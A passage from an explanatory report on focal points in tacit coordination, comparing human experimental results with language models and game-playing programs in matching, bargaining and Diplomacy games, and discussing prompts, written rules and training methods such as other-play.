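The even split and the million dollars held up well, but agreement on the grid, the meeting time and the map was much lower. It is tempting to blame cultural diversity, except that Abitbol's own comparisons give it little support. He told some participants that their partner came from another culture and said nothing about culture to the others, and the two groups did about equally well. He also compared participants from different cultural regions and reported no significant differences. (The result for the meeting time narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance,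 at 0.048, but with nine questions one such result could easily be chance.)

These tests were weak. Abitbol had no comparison group from a single culture that answered the same questions under the same conditions, so the lower agreement could come from the online format, the changed wording, a lack of effort or the half-century since Schelling's survey. His participants also had more in common than their nationalities suggest, since they all spoke English and followed the same lectures. He calls the report preliminary, and not finding an effect of culture is not good evidence that there is none.

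### Partners who know each other

If shared culture helps people coordinate by helping them predict what their partner will notice, friends should coordinate even better. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination* with 308 Swiss officer candidates who had spent four weeks training and living in classes of about 25. Each participant received a booklet with a photograph of their partner, who was either a classmate or someone they were unlikely to know, such as a student or a soldier from an earlier course. On a seven-point scale of closeness, participants rated the classmates 4.0 on average and the strangers 2.5.

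Knowing their partner gave participants a clear advantage in only one of the six games. When the first wave of participants tried to name the same year, they matched 43 percent of the time with classmates and 24 percent with strangers, because more of those paired with classmates wrote the current year, 2016. The advantage disappeared in the second wave, where the rate was about 38 percent with either kind of partner. Knowing the partner made no clear difference when participants named a number or a Swiss town.

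Playing with classmates rather than strangers made coordination worse in a game where participants chose one of three slices in a picture of a pie. The bottom slice stood out because it was white, and matching on any slice paid the same. In the first wave, 67 percent of those playing with strangers chose the white slice, compared with 52 percent of those playing with classmates. The match rate was 52 percent with strangers and 40 percent with classmates. In two other versions, where matching on the white slice paid less, participants did little better than chance with either kind of partner.

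Gächter and colleagues had anticipated that closeness might either help or hinder coordination. Two people who know they grew up in the same town have an extra candidate when they must name a town, but they also have to decide whether to choose it or the capital. The pie result is more surprising, since four weeks in the same barracks should not reveal much about which slice someone would choose. Perhaps participants tried to be clever when paired with someone they knew. The researchers say others should replicate the results before anyone relies on them.

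Feeling close to a partner may also be related to coordination in games whose options have payoffs but no descriptions. *Testing team reasoning* reports two experiments on such games. People who felt closer to their partner were somewhat more likely to choose as team reasoning recommends. The correlation was 0.18 in the first experiment, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in choices. An attempt to create the feeling artificially did not have the expected effect, so closeness may not have caused the choices.

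### Which people do models resemble?

Answers to the open questions that Ballestero and colleagues asked only partly support the idea that models trained largely on English text share American focal points in particular. One might expect this because word frequency predicts some human choices, but the models tended to choose Toyota and Paris where Americans tended to choose Ford and New York.

Paris and Toyota look like answers for an international audience. When Abitbol's mixed group had to choose a capital city to meet in, 54 percent named London or Paris. The group couldn't choose New York because it isn't a capital, but the models could have and mostly didn't.

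The evidence from people's number choices supports a different conclusion. When the models tried to match, 79 percent of their answers were 1. The table shows how often a model that chooses 1 at this rate would match people from three groups, counting only matches on 1.

| People trying to match | Share choosing 1 (%) | Matches on 1 with a model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British students, early 1990s | 40 | 32 |
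| Abitbol's group from 45 countries, 2009 | 8 | 6 |
| US residents, 2025 | 22 | 17 |

On this number question, the models are closest to the British students whom Mehta and colleagues tested more than thirty years ago. On colours they are much closer to the Americans, whom they would match about 54 percent of the time. The British students preferred red, so a model that chose blue 82 percent of the time would match one of them at most 33 percent of the time, even if all its other answers were red. The groups also differed in period, payment and wording, so these results can't be attributed to nationality alone. Still, a model's measured agreement with humans can double or halve depending on which humans it is compared with.

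Researchers often use opinion surveys to study whose culture a model resembles. They give the model questions that people in many countries have answered, on subjects such as religion, family or trust, and find the countries with the most similar answers. Surveys measure something different from matching games because a survey answer, like a "pick" answer, reports a view without regard to what anyone else will say. In a matching game, as in Krupka and Weber's norm ratings, a player can do well by matching others' answers while privately disagreeing with everyone.

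A model whose survey answers are close to a group's may still fail to coordinate with that group. Suppose people in one country mostly answer 3 on a ten-point scale and people in another mostly answer 7. A model that answers 5 is fairly close to both in a survey, but in a matching game it would match almost nobody, because a near miss earns nothing. Even a model whose opinions were indistinguishable from a Dutch person's could fail to coordinate with Dutch partners if it chose the first option on every list.

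The available scores also don't show whether models from different countries have different focal points. Aharon and colleagues tested American models (Llama) and Chinese models (Qwen), but had no answers from American or Chinese people for comparison. The language of the prompt also complicates the comparison, since German instructions changed how some models played the signalling game with the cat and the dog. A better test would put the same open questions to models in several languages and compare every set of answers with answers from people in several countries, all trying to match a partner whose country they know.

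### One model, several populations

The phrase "human focal points" is safest for answers that many populations share. Dividing money equally is a good candidate, since it was popular with Schelling's respondents, Abitbol's international group, and most players in both India and the United States. Where populations differ, a change that helps a model coordinate with one population can make it worse at coordinating with another.

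Suppose that in country X, 60 percent of people choose A, 10 percent choose B and 30 percent choose C. In country Y, the shares for A and B are reversed. The table gives the percentage of people a model would match.

| Model's choice | Country X | Country Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Always B | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Always C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Switching from B to A raises the match rate in country X by 50 points and lowers it in country Y by the same amount. Option C matches equally often in both countries but does worse on average. If 70 percent of the people in a developer's data come from country X, always choosing A matches 45 percent of that sample, compared with 30 percent for C and 25 percent for B. A developer who looks only at the overall score will therefore prefer A and won't see how badly the model does in country Y.

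A model that knows where its partner comes from could choose A with people from X and B with people from Y, and match 60 percent of both. This works only if its partners keep to their own habits. If they know the model is foreign and try to accommodate it, they may fail to match, like the American who chooses "curry" while the Briton chooses "chili".

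## Can models be trained or prompted to share human focal points?

Prompts can bring a model's choices closer to people's, but a prompt that works for one group or set of questions can backfire with another. Training on human choices has produced stronger results, including high scores in live games with people, although the programs that achieved them each play a single game and are not language models. Some researchers instead train agents not to rely on focal points at all.

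### Four ways to ask the same question

Aharon and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The plain version gave only the rules. "Saliency" added advice to choose an option entirely different from the others. They describe this prompt as asking for the option most salient to humans, but its wording doesn't mention humans. "All-features" defined the four structural cues and told the model to look for an option that uniquely satisfied one of them. "Culture" told the model that it and its partner were both people from the city, and to consider what they would like.

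The table gives normalised agreement among models trying to match.

| | People | Plain | Saliency | All-features | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Llama | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.05 | 2.66 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 2.18 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 2.31 |

The culture prompt did best in every row, but these scores measure only how well models match one another. The samples that combined human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B test whether the prompts helped models match people. The next table shows how much normalised agreement changed when the model's answers were added to the human ones. It also estimates how often a person and the model would match, using the rule for pooled answers and assuming five options and a self-agreement score of 2 for the model.

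| Prompt | Change, Amsterdam | Change, Nottingham | Estimated matches, Amsterdam (%) | Estimated matches, Nottingham (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.54 | −0.87 | 14 | 11 |
| Saliency | +0.01 | −1.04 | 36 | 4 |
| All-features | −0.06 | −0.66 | 33 | 19 |
| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 | 32 | 26 |

Two people matched 37 percent of the time in Amsterdam and 44 percent in Nottingham, compared with 20 percent for random choice. The estimates are rough. Each half point of self-agreement above 2 would lower them by 5 percentage points, and sampling error could move them by about 4 percentage points either way, so the last three prompts can't be ranked for Amsterdam.

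With the saliency prompt, GPT-oss-120B coordinated with participants in Amsterdam about as well as another person would, but did much worse than chance with those in Nottingham. This fits the participants' own choices, since the Dutch often coordinated on an odd one out, such as Mannheim, while the English tended to prefer famous or attractive options like Paris, Florida and money. The prompt gave the model a rule that suited the Dutch answers, but it didn't give the model a general sense of what people find salient.

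The culture prompt worked best of the four prompts in Nottingham, but the model still did much worse than a human partner. Greater self-agreement is unlikely to explain the whole improvement there, because self-agreement would have had to rise by about 1.5, and it rose by less than 0.2 in the Llama and Qwen models.

The culture prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a person, so it is harder to say which part of the prompt helped. With the "pick" instruction, which involves no partner in either version, mentioning Nottingham moved the change in the combined score from −0.19 to +0.15. This suggests that the reference to the city had some effect of its own.

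The prompt could also lead a model to base its answers on local trivia. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour. Red may have been a good answer anyway, but people guessing one another's choice of year favoured 2000 rather than 1978.

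The search-and-rescue test had a similar problem. GPT-5.5 classified 36 of the 65 hikers as having ended up near a salient feature. For those 36, the best prompt that Aharon and colleagues tried reduced the average error by 170 metres. But it hardly helped across all 65 cases, so it must have increased the average error by about 186 metres for the other 29. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a stricter standard and classified only 19 hikers that way. The prompt reduced the average error by 203 metres for those 19, so it must have increased it by about 68 metres for the other 46.

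### Written rules against arbitrary conventions

The prompts above are meant to point a model towards the right focal point. Hayler and colleagues instead wrote a rule to stop models from relying on conventions that their partners may not share, as models did in the Cat and Dog game. They call such a rule a "coordination-friendly definition" and suggest that independent developers could agree to give all their agents the same one.

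The first version of the warning tells an agent to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent can check whether a different but equivalent convention could replace the signal, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. This version led every pair of models to score 5 in Cat and Dog. The table shows average scores in four of the games when models played copies of themselves.

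| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, no rule | Grok 4.1 Fast, rule | GPT-5.2, no rule | GPT-5.2, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten-round Cat and Dog | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

Hayler and colleagues report that the rule reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate the rule's benefit because, in the ten-round game, they counted only a score of 49.5 or less as a failure, so agents that revealed the answer every time and scored exactly 50 never failed. Without the rule, the same models learned a convention over the ten rounds and scored far higher.

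In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. A collapse deducts 1,000 points, and each turn deducts 1. With the rule, Grok 4.1 Fast evidently stopped destroying the bridge, but its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent because the agents often waited for each other to go first. One agent has to go first, but the rule discourages arbitrary roles like that one.

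The rule also suppressed a convention that had worked in the symmetrical Tiny Hanabi, pairing letters with numbers. The average score for programs written by different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1, less than the 8 they could have guaranteed by playing B. In Cat and Dog, where the programs had no shared convention to suppress, the average rose from −0.5 to 4.5.

Applied literally, the rule would exclude many human focal points. Two people could meet at 11 as easily as at noon, and match on tails as easily as on heads. The rule doesn't account for which of these a partner is likely to choose. It is most useful when a safe option exists. Heads or tails has no safe option, so an agent that refuses to use a convention can only guess.

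### Finding a better rule automatically

Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for a better rule. The search started with five candidates and ran for 20 rounds, each with these steps:

1. GPT-5.4 altered one of the best rules so far, for example by adding, removing or rewording a point.
2. A critic model revised programs by Grok 4.1 Fast to comply with the new rule, and the revised programs played one another at either Cat and Dog or Brittle Bridge.
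3. If the new rule beat the one it came from, the search tested it more thoroughly on both games.
4. The search kept the new rule unless another was at least as good on both games and better on one.

The winning rule is about a third as long as the original. Under it, agents should prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one particular unstated reason. This seems closer than the original rule to what a good focal point requires. For example, the number 1 is the smallest positive whole number and the first that people count, so partners can choose it for different reasons.

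The new rule worked better than the handwritten one when Grok 4.1 Fast chose its moves during play, even though the search had used only programs written in advance. It also brought modest gains when programs written by different models played one another. But across the other models tested, it didn't help when both programs came from the same model, and neither rule raised scores in the simplified version of Hanabi.

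Giving models examples was less reliable than giving them a rule. When the prompt included successful play from three other games, the average score in Cat and Dog rose from 3.3 to 4.3, compared with 5 for the handwritten rule. Each pairing played only five games, so the improvement from examples may be noise.

The partners in these experiments were all models. A human Bob would presumably benefit just as much when Alice removes the wall, because he needs no convention to recognise a cat. The experiments don't show whether either rule would help a model find an answer that a person would choose.

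### Learning from human choices

Zuckerman and colleagues developed a method for that purpose long before language models. They call it focal point learning, and it has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices in many randomly generated matching games.
2. Describe each option by four numbers, for its centrality, extremeness, firstness and singularity (how unusual it is).
3. Train a program to predict people's choices from those numbers alone.
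4. In a new game, calculate the numbers and choose the option that the program predicts.

In their main game, players saw a five-by-five board of coloured squares with three identical piles of money, and tried to choose the same pile as other players. Suppose one pile is three steps from the starting square, on a fairly rare colour, and scores 0.75 for both firstness and singularity. A second pile is two steps away on a common colour, so it scores 0.875 for firstness and 0.5 for singularity. The first pile has the higher simple average, 0.75 to 0.69. If the human data show that people care more about distance than colour, the trained program can learn to choose the second.

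Learning the weights is useful because the cues affect people's choices to different degrees. When the researchers asked people "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 chose heads. When they asked "Tails or Heads?", only 13 of 29 did. The order matters to people, but a program that always chose the first option would miss their preference for heads itself.

The researchers compared focal point learning with the same learning algorithms trained on the raw contents of each game, such as the colour of every square. In three games, training on raw data gave predictions only 5 to 10 percentage points better than guessing. Focal point learning improved on those predictions by 28 percentage points for piles of money, 22 for election candidates and 18 for shapes. It also beat a program that used the four cues without learning their weights. On boards where one pile stood out most strongly, it predicted the human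 choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on human choices at a much larger scale. They created their model, Centaur, by further training (fine-tuning) Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. This is evidence that fine-tuning can teach a language model a lot about human behaviour, but predicting behaviour in general is different from matching a partner's choice.

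How well a model matches people depends on which human choices a developer uses. A model that had learned only from the free choices in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues would name the number 7 and match 14 percent of the people trying to coordinate. A model that had learned from people trying to coordinate would name 1 and match 40 percent.

### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

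In a pure coordination game, a player who can accurately predict their partner's most likely choice should copy it. In most other games, imitating people is not the best response to them. Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy had to handle both parts of this problem.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players can hardly win without such help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so their moves are their only signals.

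Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves, which works well when two players have strictly opposed interests. This method can fail when cooperation matters, because the copies may develop conventions that people don't use. DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version but did badly with other players in the full game. Programs that instead imitate people tend to play worse than those people.

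Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches. Their program looks for moves that maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from human play

where the distance measures how far the program's move probabilities differ from those of a model that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *h* is the probability that a person would make a move and *v* is the move's expected value, the best compromise is to choose each move with probability proportional to *h* × *e*^(*v*/λ).

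Suppose people choose move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, but B is worth 0.1 more. The table shows how often the program would choose each.

| λ | Move A (%) | Move B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.01 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 |

The program plays almost exactly like a person when λ is large and takes the better move when λ is small. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ at 0.1, their program predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much higher.

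*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then separated prediction from action. Its program, Diplodocus, predicts what others will do by assuming a mixture of players, some close to human habits and some more intent on winning. It chooses its own moves with a very small λ, so it can exploit those predictions without copying human mistakes. On the first turn it uses a larger λ, so that its openings resemble human ones. It also trained against itself under these assumptions to learn how good a position is when the other players are fairly human.

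Four programs and 62 people played a tournament of 200 games. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among seven players would be about 14 percent.

| Program | Training | Average score (%) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27 | 1 |
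| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull | 26 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of people | 23 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top three programs, but all three learned from human data and clearly did better than DORA. General skill at the game could explain part of the difference. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

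Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began by imitating people and then improved through ordinary self-play. Despite that start, its moves became less like human ones as training went on, while those of Diplodocus-High stayed close. Something similar might happen to a language model, which first learns to imitate human text and may then be trained heavily for reward. If so, developers who want it to keep human focal points may need to keep its choices close to human ones throughout that training.

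### Ignoring the labels

Other-play is a training method with nearly the opposite aim. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points usually depend on labels that mean something to both players because of a shared background. Their method is for partners who don't share such labels. During training, the agent's partner sees the game with its interchangeable parts relabelled at random. A convention such as "always choose lever 3" then fails, because the partner's lever 3 may be a different one. The agent learns to rely only on features that relabelling doesn't change.

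Suppose there are five levers, and two players earn money only if they choose the same one. Four levers pay 1 and the fifth pays 0.9. Agents trained with copies of themselves could settle on any of the four better levers, so two such agents from different developers would match about a quarter of the time. An agent trained with other-play would choose the fifth lever, because it is the only one that can be told apart from the others however the levers are relabelled. Two of these agents would earn 0.9 every time.

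People might well choose the fifth lever too, because it is the odd one out. But people and other-play agents behave differently when only the labels distinguish the options. Other-play treats heads and tails as interchangeable, so its agents match half the time, while Schelling's respondents would have matched about three-quarters of the time. An agent trained with other-play would also match a person only half the time, however strongly people favoured heads.

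Learning human labels is therefore better when the partner is a person and developers have good evidence of what similar people choose. Other-play makes more sense for agents whose developers can't assume a common language or interface, especially if the game offers a safe option. The approaches can also be combined. In Cat and Dog, an agent could use data on human choices to estimate how likely a person is to read a lit bulb as "cat", then remove the wall unless that probability was above 75 percent.

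### New questions, people and partners

A trained agent might only have memorised the games in its data. To check for this, Zuckerman and colleagues tested programs trained on the original board on altered ones. When they replaced the colours with four textures and changed the grid to six by four, focal point learning still predicted about 62 percent of human choices, a drop of around 5 points. The program trained on raw data fell to the level of guessing. The four cues still applied to the new board, but a programmer had to decide how to calculate them for this kind of game. Nobody has given Diplodocus a comparable test, and it can play only Diplomacy.

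A program adapted to a new population may need new information as well as new weights. When the researchers gave the five election candidates surnames, the share of participants choosing the one named Cohen rose from 16 to 27 percent. The participants were students in Israel, where Cohen is a common name. None of the general cues would explain this, but adding a small bonus for the name improved the program's accuracy by 9 percent. In a small trial with 14 computer science graduate students, some players preferred piles in a straight line from the start, even when other piles were closer. These players worked in robotics, where it is better to avoid turning a robot, and they knew that their partners came from the same class.

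The least tested question is how people choose when they know their partner is a machine. Zuckerman and colleagues scored their programs against recorded choices by people who were trying to match other people. Those recordings can fairly replace a live game only if people would choose the same way with a machine, and in the planet game of Dvorak and colleagues they did not. The Diplomacy tournament avoided this problem by hiding which player was the program. People who use a language model agent will usually know it is a machine, so a developer would need to train it on choices people make with a machine partner, and update that data as people's expectations of machines change.

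## Do focal points still work when interests conflict?

People still use focal points when they disagree about which outcome is best, but their choices match much less often, and sometimes no more often than by chance. This matters for Schelling's larger argument because adversaries usually care how a dispute ends. Two countries may both want to avoid a wider war, but each prefers a settlement or a limit on the fighting that favours its own side.

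Economists study this problem with a game called Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together but can't communicate. She would rather watch football and he would rather see a ballet. In the table, the first number in each cell is her gain and the second is his.

| | He goes to the football | He goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| She goes to the ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

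Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59 percent. They then meet about 48 percent of the time (2 × 10/17 × 7/17) and earn about 4.1 points each on average. Either player would do better if they always met at the other's favourite, where they would earn 7.

Schelling thought that a focal point could help people coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. Suppose a man and a woman want to meet, and the football stadium is the obvious place. The man earns 7 if they meet there, 10 if they meet at the ballet, and nothing if they miss each other. If he thinks she will go to the stadium with probability *r*, going there earns him 7*r* on average and going to the ballet earns him 10(1 − *r*). He should choose the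 stadium if *r* is more than about 59 percent. If the two payoffs were 10 and 11, about 52 percent would be enough. On this reasoning, a small conflict of interest should hardly matter.

### Very small differences

In experiments, focal points work much less well when interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players often coordinated on a salient label when the payoffs were equal, but that labels lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed even by a tiny amount. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that in some games with two options, a payoff difference of 2 percent led players to match less often than they would have by choosing at random.

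Pairs do worse than chance only if players share some habit, and Crawford and colleagues explain that habit with a level-k model. They assume that a level-0 player leans towards whichever option pays them more and uses labels only to break ties. A level-1 woman therefore expects the man to go to the ballet, which he prefers, so she goes there too. A level-1 man goes to the football, which she prefers, for the same reason, and they miss each other because both gave in. Level-2 players expect their partner to give in, so they go to the event they prefer themselves, and two of them also miss each other. If a share *s* of players give in, a pair matches with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is never more than half and is 42 percent when 70 percent give in.

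The level-k model wrongly predicts that labels are useless whenever payoffs differ, as the later experiments show. It also fails when one of the options is a compromise. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and others in which players chose among three options with no salient labels. When the options paid the two players (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), 69 percent chose the equal one, although the model predicts that nobody above level 0 would. When the third option paid (9, 8) instead, only 5.6 percent chose it. It was the odd one out, and a pair who both chose it would have earned far more on average than a pair who guessed between the other two. But both players would have been better off with (10, 9). An equal split was also the most popular choice among the American and Indian players in Jackson and Xing's game. Players seem more willing to accept a small loss for a fair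 outcome than for one that is merely unusual.

In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether making a match worth more would stop small payoff differences from disrupting coordination. Higher stakes led more players to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, higher stakes made no difference, and players matched about as often as the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model predict.

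### Claiming discs on a table

In tacit bargaining, players who can't communicate both gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. Isoni and colleagues studied it by having people claim particular things instead of naming the same option, which is closer to real bargaining. Each of 118 students saw a table with two discs and their own base at one end. They claimed the discs they wanted, and paired students earned money only if their claims didn't overlap. In half the games, each disc lay nearer to one player, which suggested an obvious division. In the other half, both discs lay midway between the players.

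The researchers also varied how much players knew. Sometimes both players saw all the values, sometimes each saw only their own values, and sometimes they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which. The table gives the percentage of pairs that would have matched. In the "large difference" games, one disc was worth roughly £10 more than the other.

| Values of the discs | What players saw | One disc near each player | Both discs midway |
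|---|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | Everything | 80 | 48 |
| £10 and £11, opposed interests | Everything | 58 | 47 |
| Large difference, opposed interests | Everything | 52 | 47 |
| £10 and £11 | Own values only | 52 | 48 |
| Large difference | Own values only | 51 | 47 |
| £10 and £11 | Neither player's values | 64 | 50 |
| Large difference | Neither player's values | 62 | 46 |

A conflict over £1 removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having a disc near each player. Greed can't have been the main reason, because only 42 percent of players who claimed a single disc in that game took the one worth more to them. The level-k model predicts that most players will take the less valuable disc when the difference is small. When the difference was large, 54 percent took the more valuable disc.

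Isoni and colleagues had expected players to coordinate better when they couldn't see each other's payoffs. Real negotiators seldom know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side, so laboratory games that show both players' payoffs might exaggerate the conflict. But players who saw only their own values matched no more often than those who saw everything, and in the £10 and £11 game they matched significantly less often. A player's private values can't help the pair coordinate, because the partner can't see them. Yet when the discs differed greatly in value, 82 percent of those who claimed one disc took the one worth more to them. If everyone did that, pairs would match half the time, and the actual rate was almost exactly that.

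This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply focal points to adversaries, who usually know their own interests better than the other side's. Players matched more often when all the values were hidden, since they then had only the positions to go by, but still less often than when both discs were worth £10. Perhaps knowing that their interests might conflict distracted some of them, or the extra complexity of the game did.

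### Making the focal point more obvious

*Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) left the payoffs visible and strengthened the cue. Players tried to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and the rest white. The red slice stands out more among ten white slices than beside just one. One white slice reversed the two players' payoffs, and all the others paid the same as the red one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that would have matched among 210 students, each of whom saw only one size of pie.

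| Payoffs on the red slice | On the reversed slice | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 58 | 71 | 84 | 85 |
| 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1 | 50 | 57 | 63 | 61 |
| 11, 10 | 10, 11 | 50 | 47 | 54 | 58 |
| 13, 8 | 8, 13 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 57 |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 49 | 42 | 50 | 57 |

More slices raised the match rate in every row, but even when the red slice was most conspicuous, players with opposed interests matched less often than players with equal payoffs did on the three-slice pie. The match rate in the last row was 57 percent. Random choice among all eleven slices would have given 9 percent, but players hardly ever chose the ordinary white slices, and tossing a coin between the other two, the red slice and the reversed one, would have given 50 percent.

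In a second experiment, another 98 students saw pies of all four sizes and chose the red slice more often than students in the first experiment in nearly every game. With two slices and payoffs of 10.1 and 10, 85 percent chose red, compared with 54 percent of those who saw only two-slice pies. The number of slices no longer made a significant difference in most games. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that students recognised red as the solution on the larger pies and then applied it to the smaller ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in their first round, and the gap on the smaller pies widened as they played, which fits this explanation. Nobody learned their results until the end, so players could apparently pick up this habit just from seeing clear examples.

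Stronger salience can also make coordination worse. In one game, both players earned 10 on the red slice and 11 on a particular white one, so their interests did not conflict. With two slices, 96 percent chose the better white slice and pairs matched 93 percent of the time. With eleven slices, 27 percent chose red and the match rate fell to 59 percent. Language models split similarly when Hayler and colleagues had them choose between levers, one of which paid 1 percent more while another had an arrow pointing at it.

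### Models and the Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues tested models on a related game, the Bargaining Table. Two players, Blue and Orange, have squares on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs. Each player secretly assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they assigned it to earns its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value.

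On one board, Blue is at row 6, column 2 and Orange is at row 6, column 9. These are the five discs:

| Disc (row, column) | Value | Nearer player |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 | 3 | Blue |
| 4, 4 | 3 | Blue |
| 1, 7 | 3 | Orange |
| 1, 8 | 1 | Orange |
| 9, 8 | 2 | Orange |

If each disc goes to the nearer player, both players earn 6 points. But all 32 ways of dividing the discs are Nash equilibria, even the one that gives everything to Orange, because a player who departs from the division only creates a dispute. If both players claim everything, each loses 2.4 points.

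Two players who are both willing to share equally can still lose most of their earnings if they have different divisions in mind. Suppose Blue proposes a different equal division, in which Blue gets the discs at (4, 4) and (1, 7) and Orange gets the rest. This would also earn them 6 points each if both chose it. But if Orange assigns each disc to the nearer player, they disagree about two discs worth 3 points each, and both end up with 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 points.

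The human data come from an earlier experiment in which 93 university students played both roles. Aharon and colleagues matched the students' recorded choices as Orange with choices by GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B as Blue. They reported total payoffs over ten boards, which also reveal how often the players agreed. Two programs that claim every disc lose 20.8 points each, so the boards must hold 104 points in all. Each point of value the players agree on adds 1 to their combined earnings, and each disputed point subtracts 0.4. If they agree on a share *a* of the value, then

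combined earnings = 104*a* − 41.6(1 − *a*)

The last column of the table shows the result of solving this for *a*. The model scores are averages over three levels of reasoning effort, with no extra advice in the prompt.

| Blue player | Blue's earnings | Human partner's earnings | Value agreed on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 64 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 61 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 70 |
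| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 74 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 47 |

GPT-oss-120B agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. It must have predicted to some extent which discs people would claim, because it reached agreement on 70 percent of the value, more than generosity alone would achieve. The greedy program reached agreement on 47 percent, so a program that gave everything away would have reached agreement on the other 53 percent. The same model did much worse on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, where it matched people about as often as random choice would, or less often.

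Even so, the rule of giving each disc to the nearer player did better than either model. A model could get such a result by following that rule imperfectly, with no broader sense of what people would consider a natural division. On the board above, nearness and equality favour the same division, so a player could reach it by following either. Totals over ten boards can't show whether models depart from the rule when people do. Separate results for boards where nearness gives one player almost everything would show this.

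GPT-oss-20B earned as much as the larger model but left its human partners with 13 points fewer, because it claimed more than they would concede. Model size mattered more than reasoning effort, which had little effect. Asking GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff lowered its earnings slightly, to 27.3, although claiming everything would have earned 37.5 against these students. Because the penalty is low, claiming a disc is better than conceding it whenever the probability *r* that the partner will concede it is more than one-seventh. Claiming earns 1.2*r* − 0.2 per point of the disc's value, while conceding earns −0.2*r*. Players have much more reason to look for the division their partner expects in Battle of the Sexes, where a failed claim loses the whole prize.

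### Taking turns

Players can take turns getting their preferred outcome when a game is repeated, a fair solution that a single round doesn't allow, but GPT-4 failed to do this in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. The game was Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs as the football and ballet table, so a pair that alternated for ten rounds would earn 85 points each. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a program that alternated, so the two matched in only five rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points to the program's 35.

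GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers changed the option names, currencies and cover stories, including one about a cooking competition. When they gradually changed the payoffs, it switched to whichever option now gave it the higher payoff and stayed with it. When it only observed the same game, it could predict the program's moves from the third round, two rounds sooner than when it played. The predict-first prompt that helped it match people also led it to alternate with the program from the fifth round, and the two matched in eight of the ten rounds.

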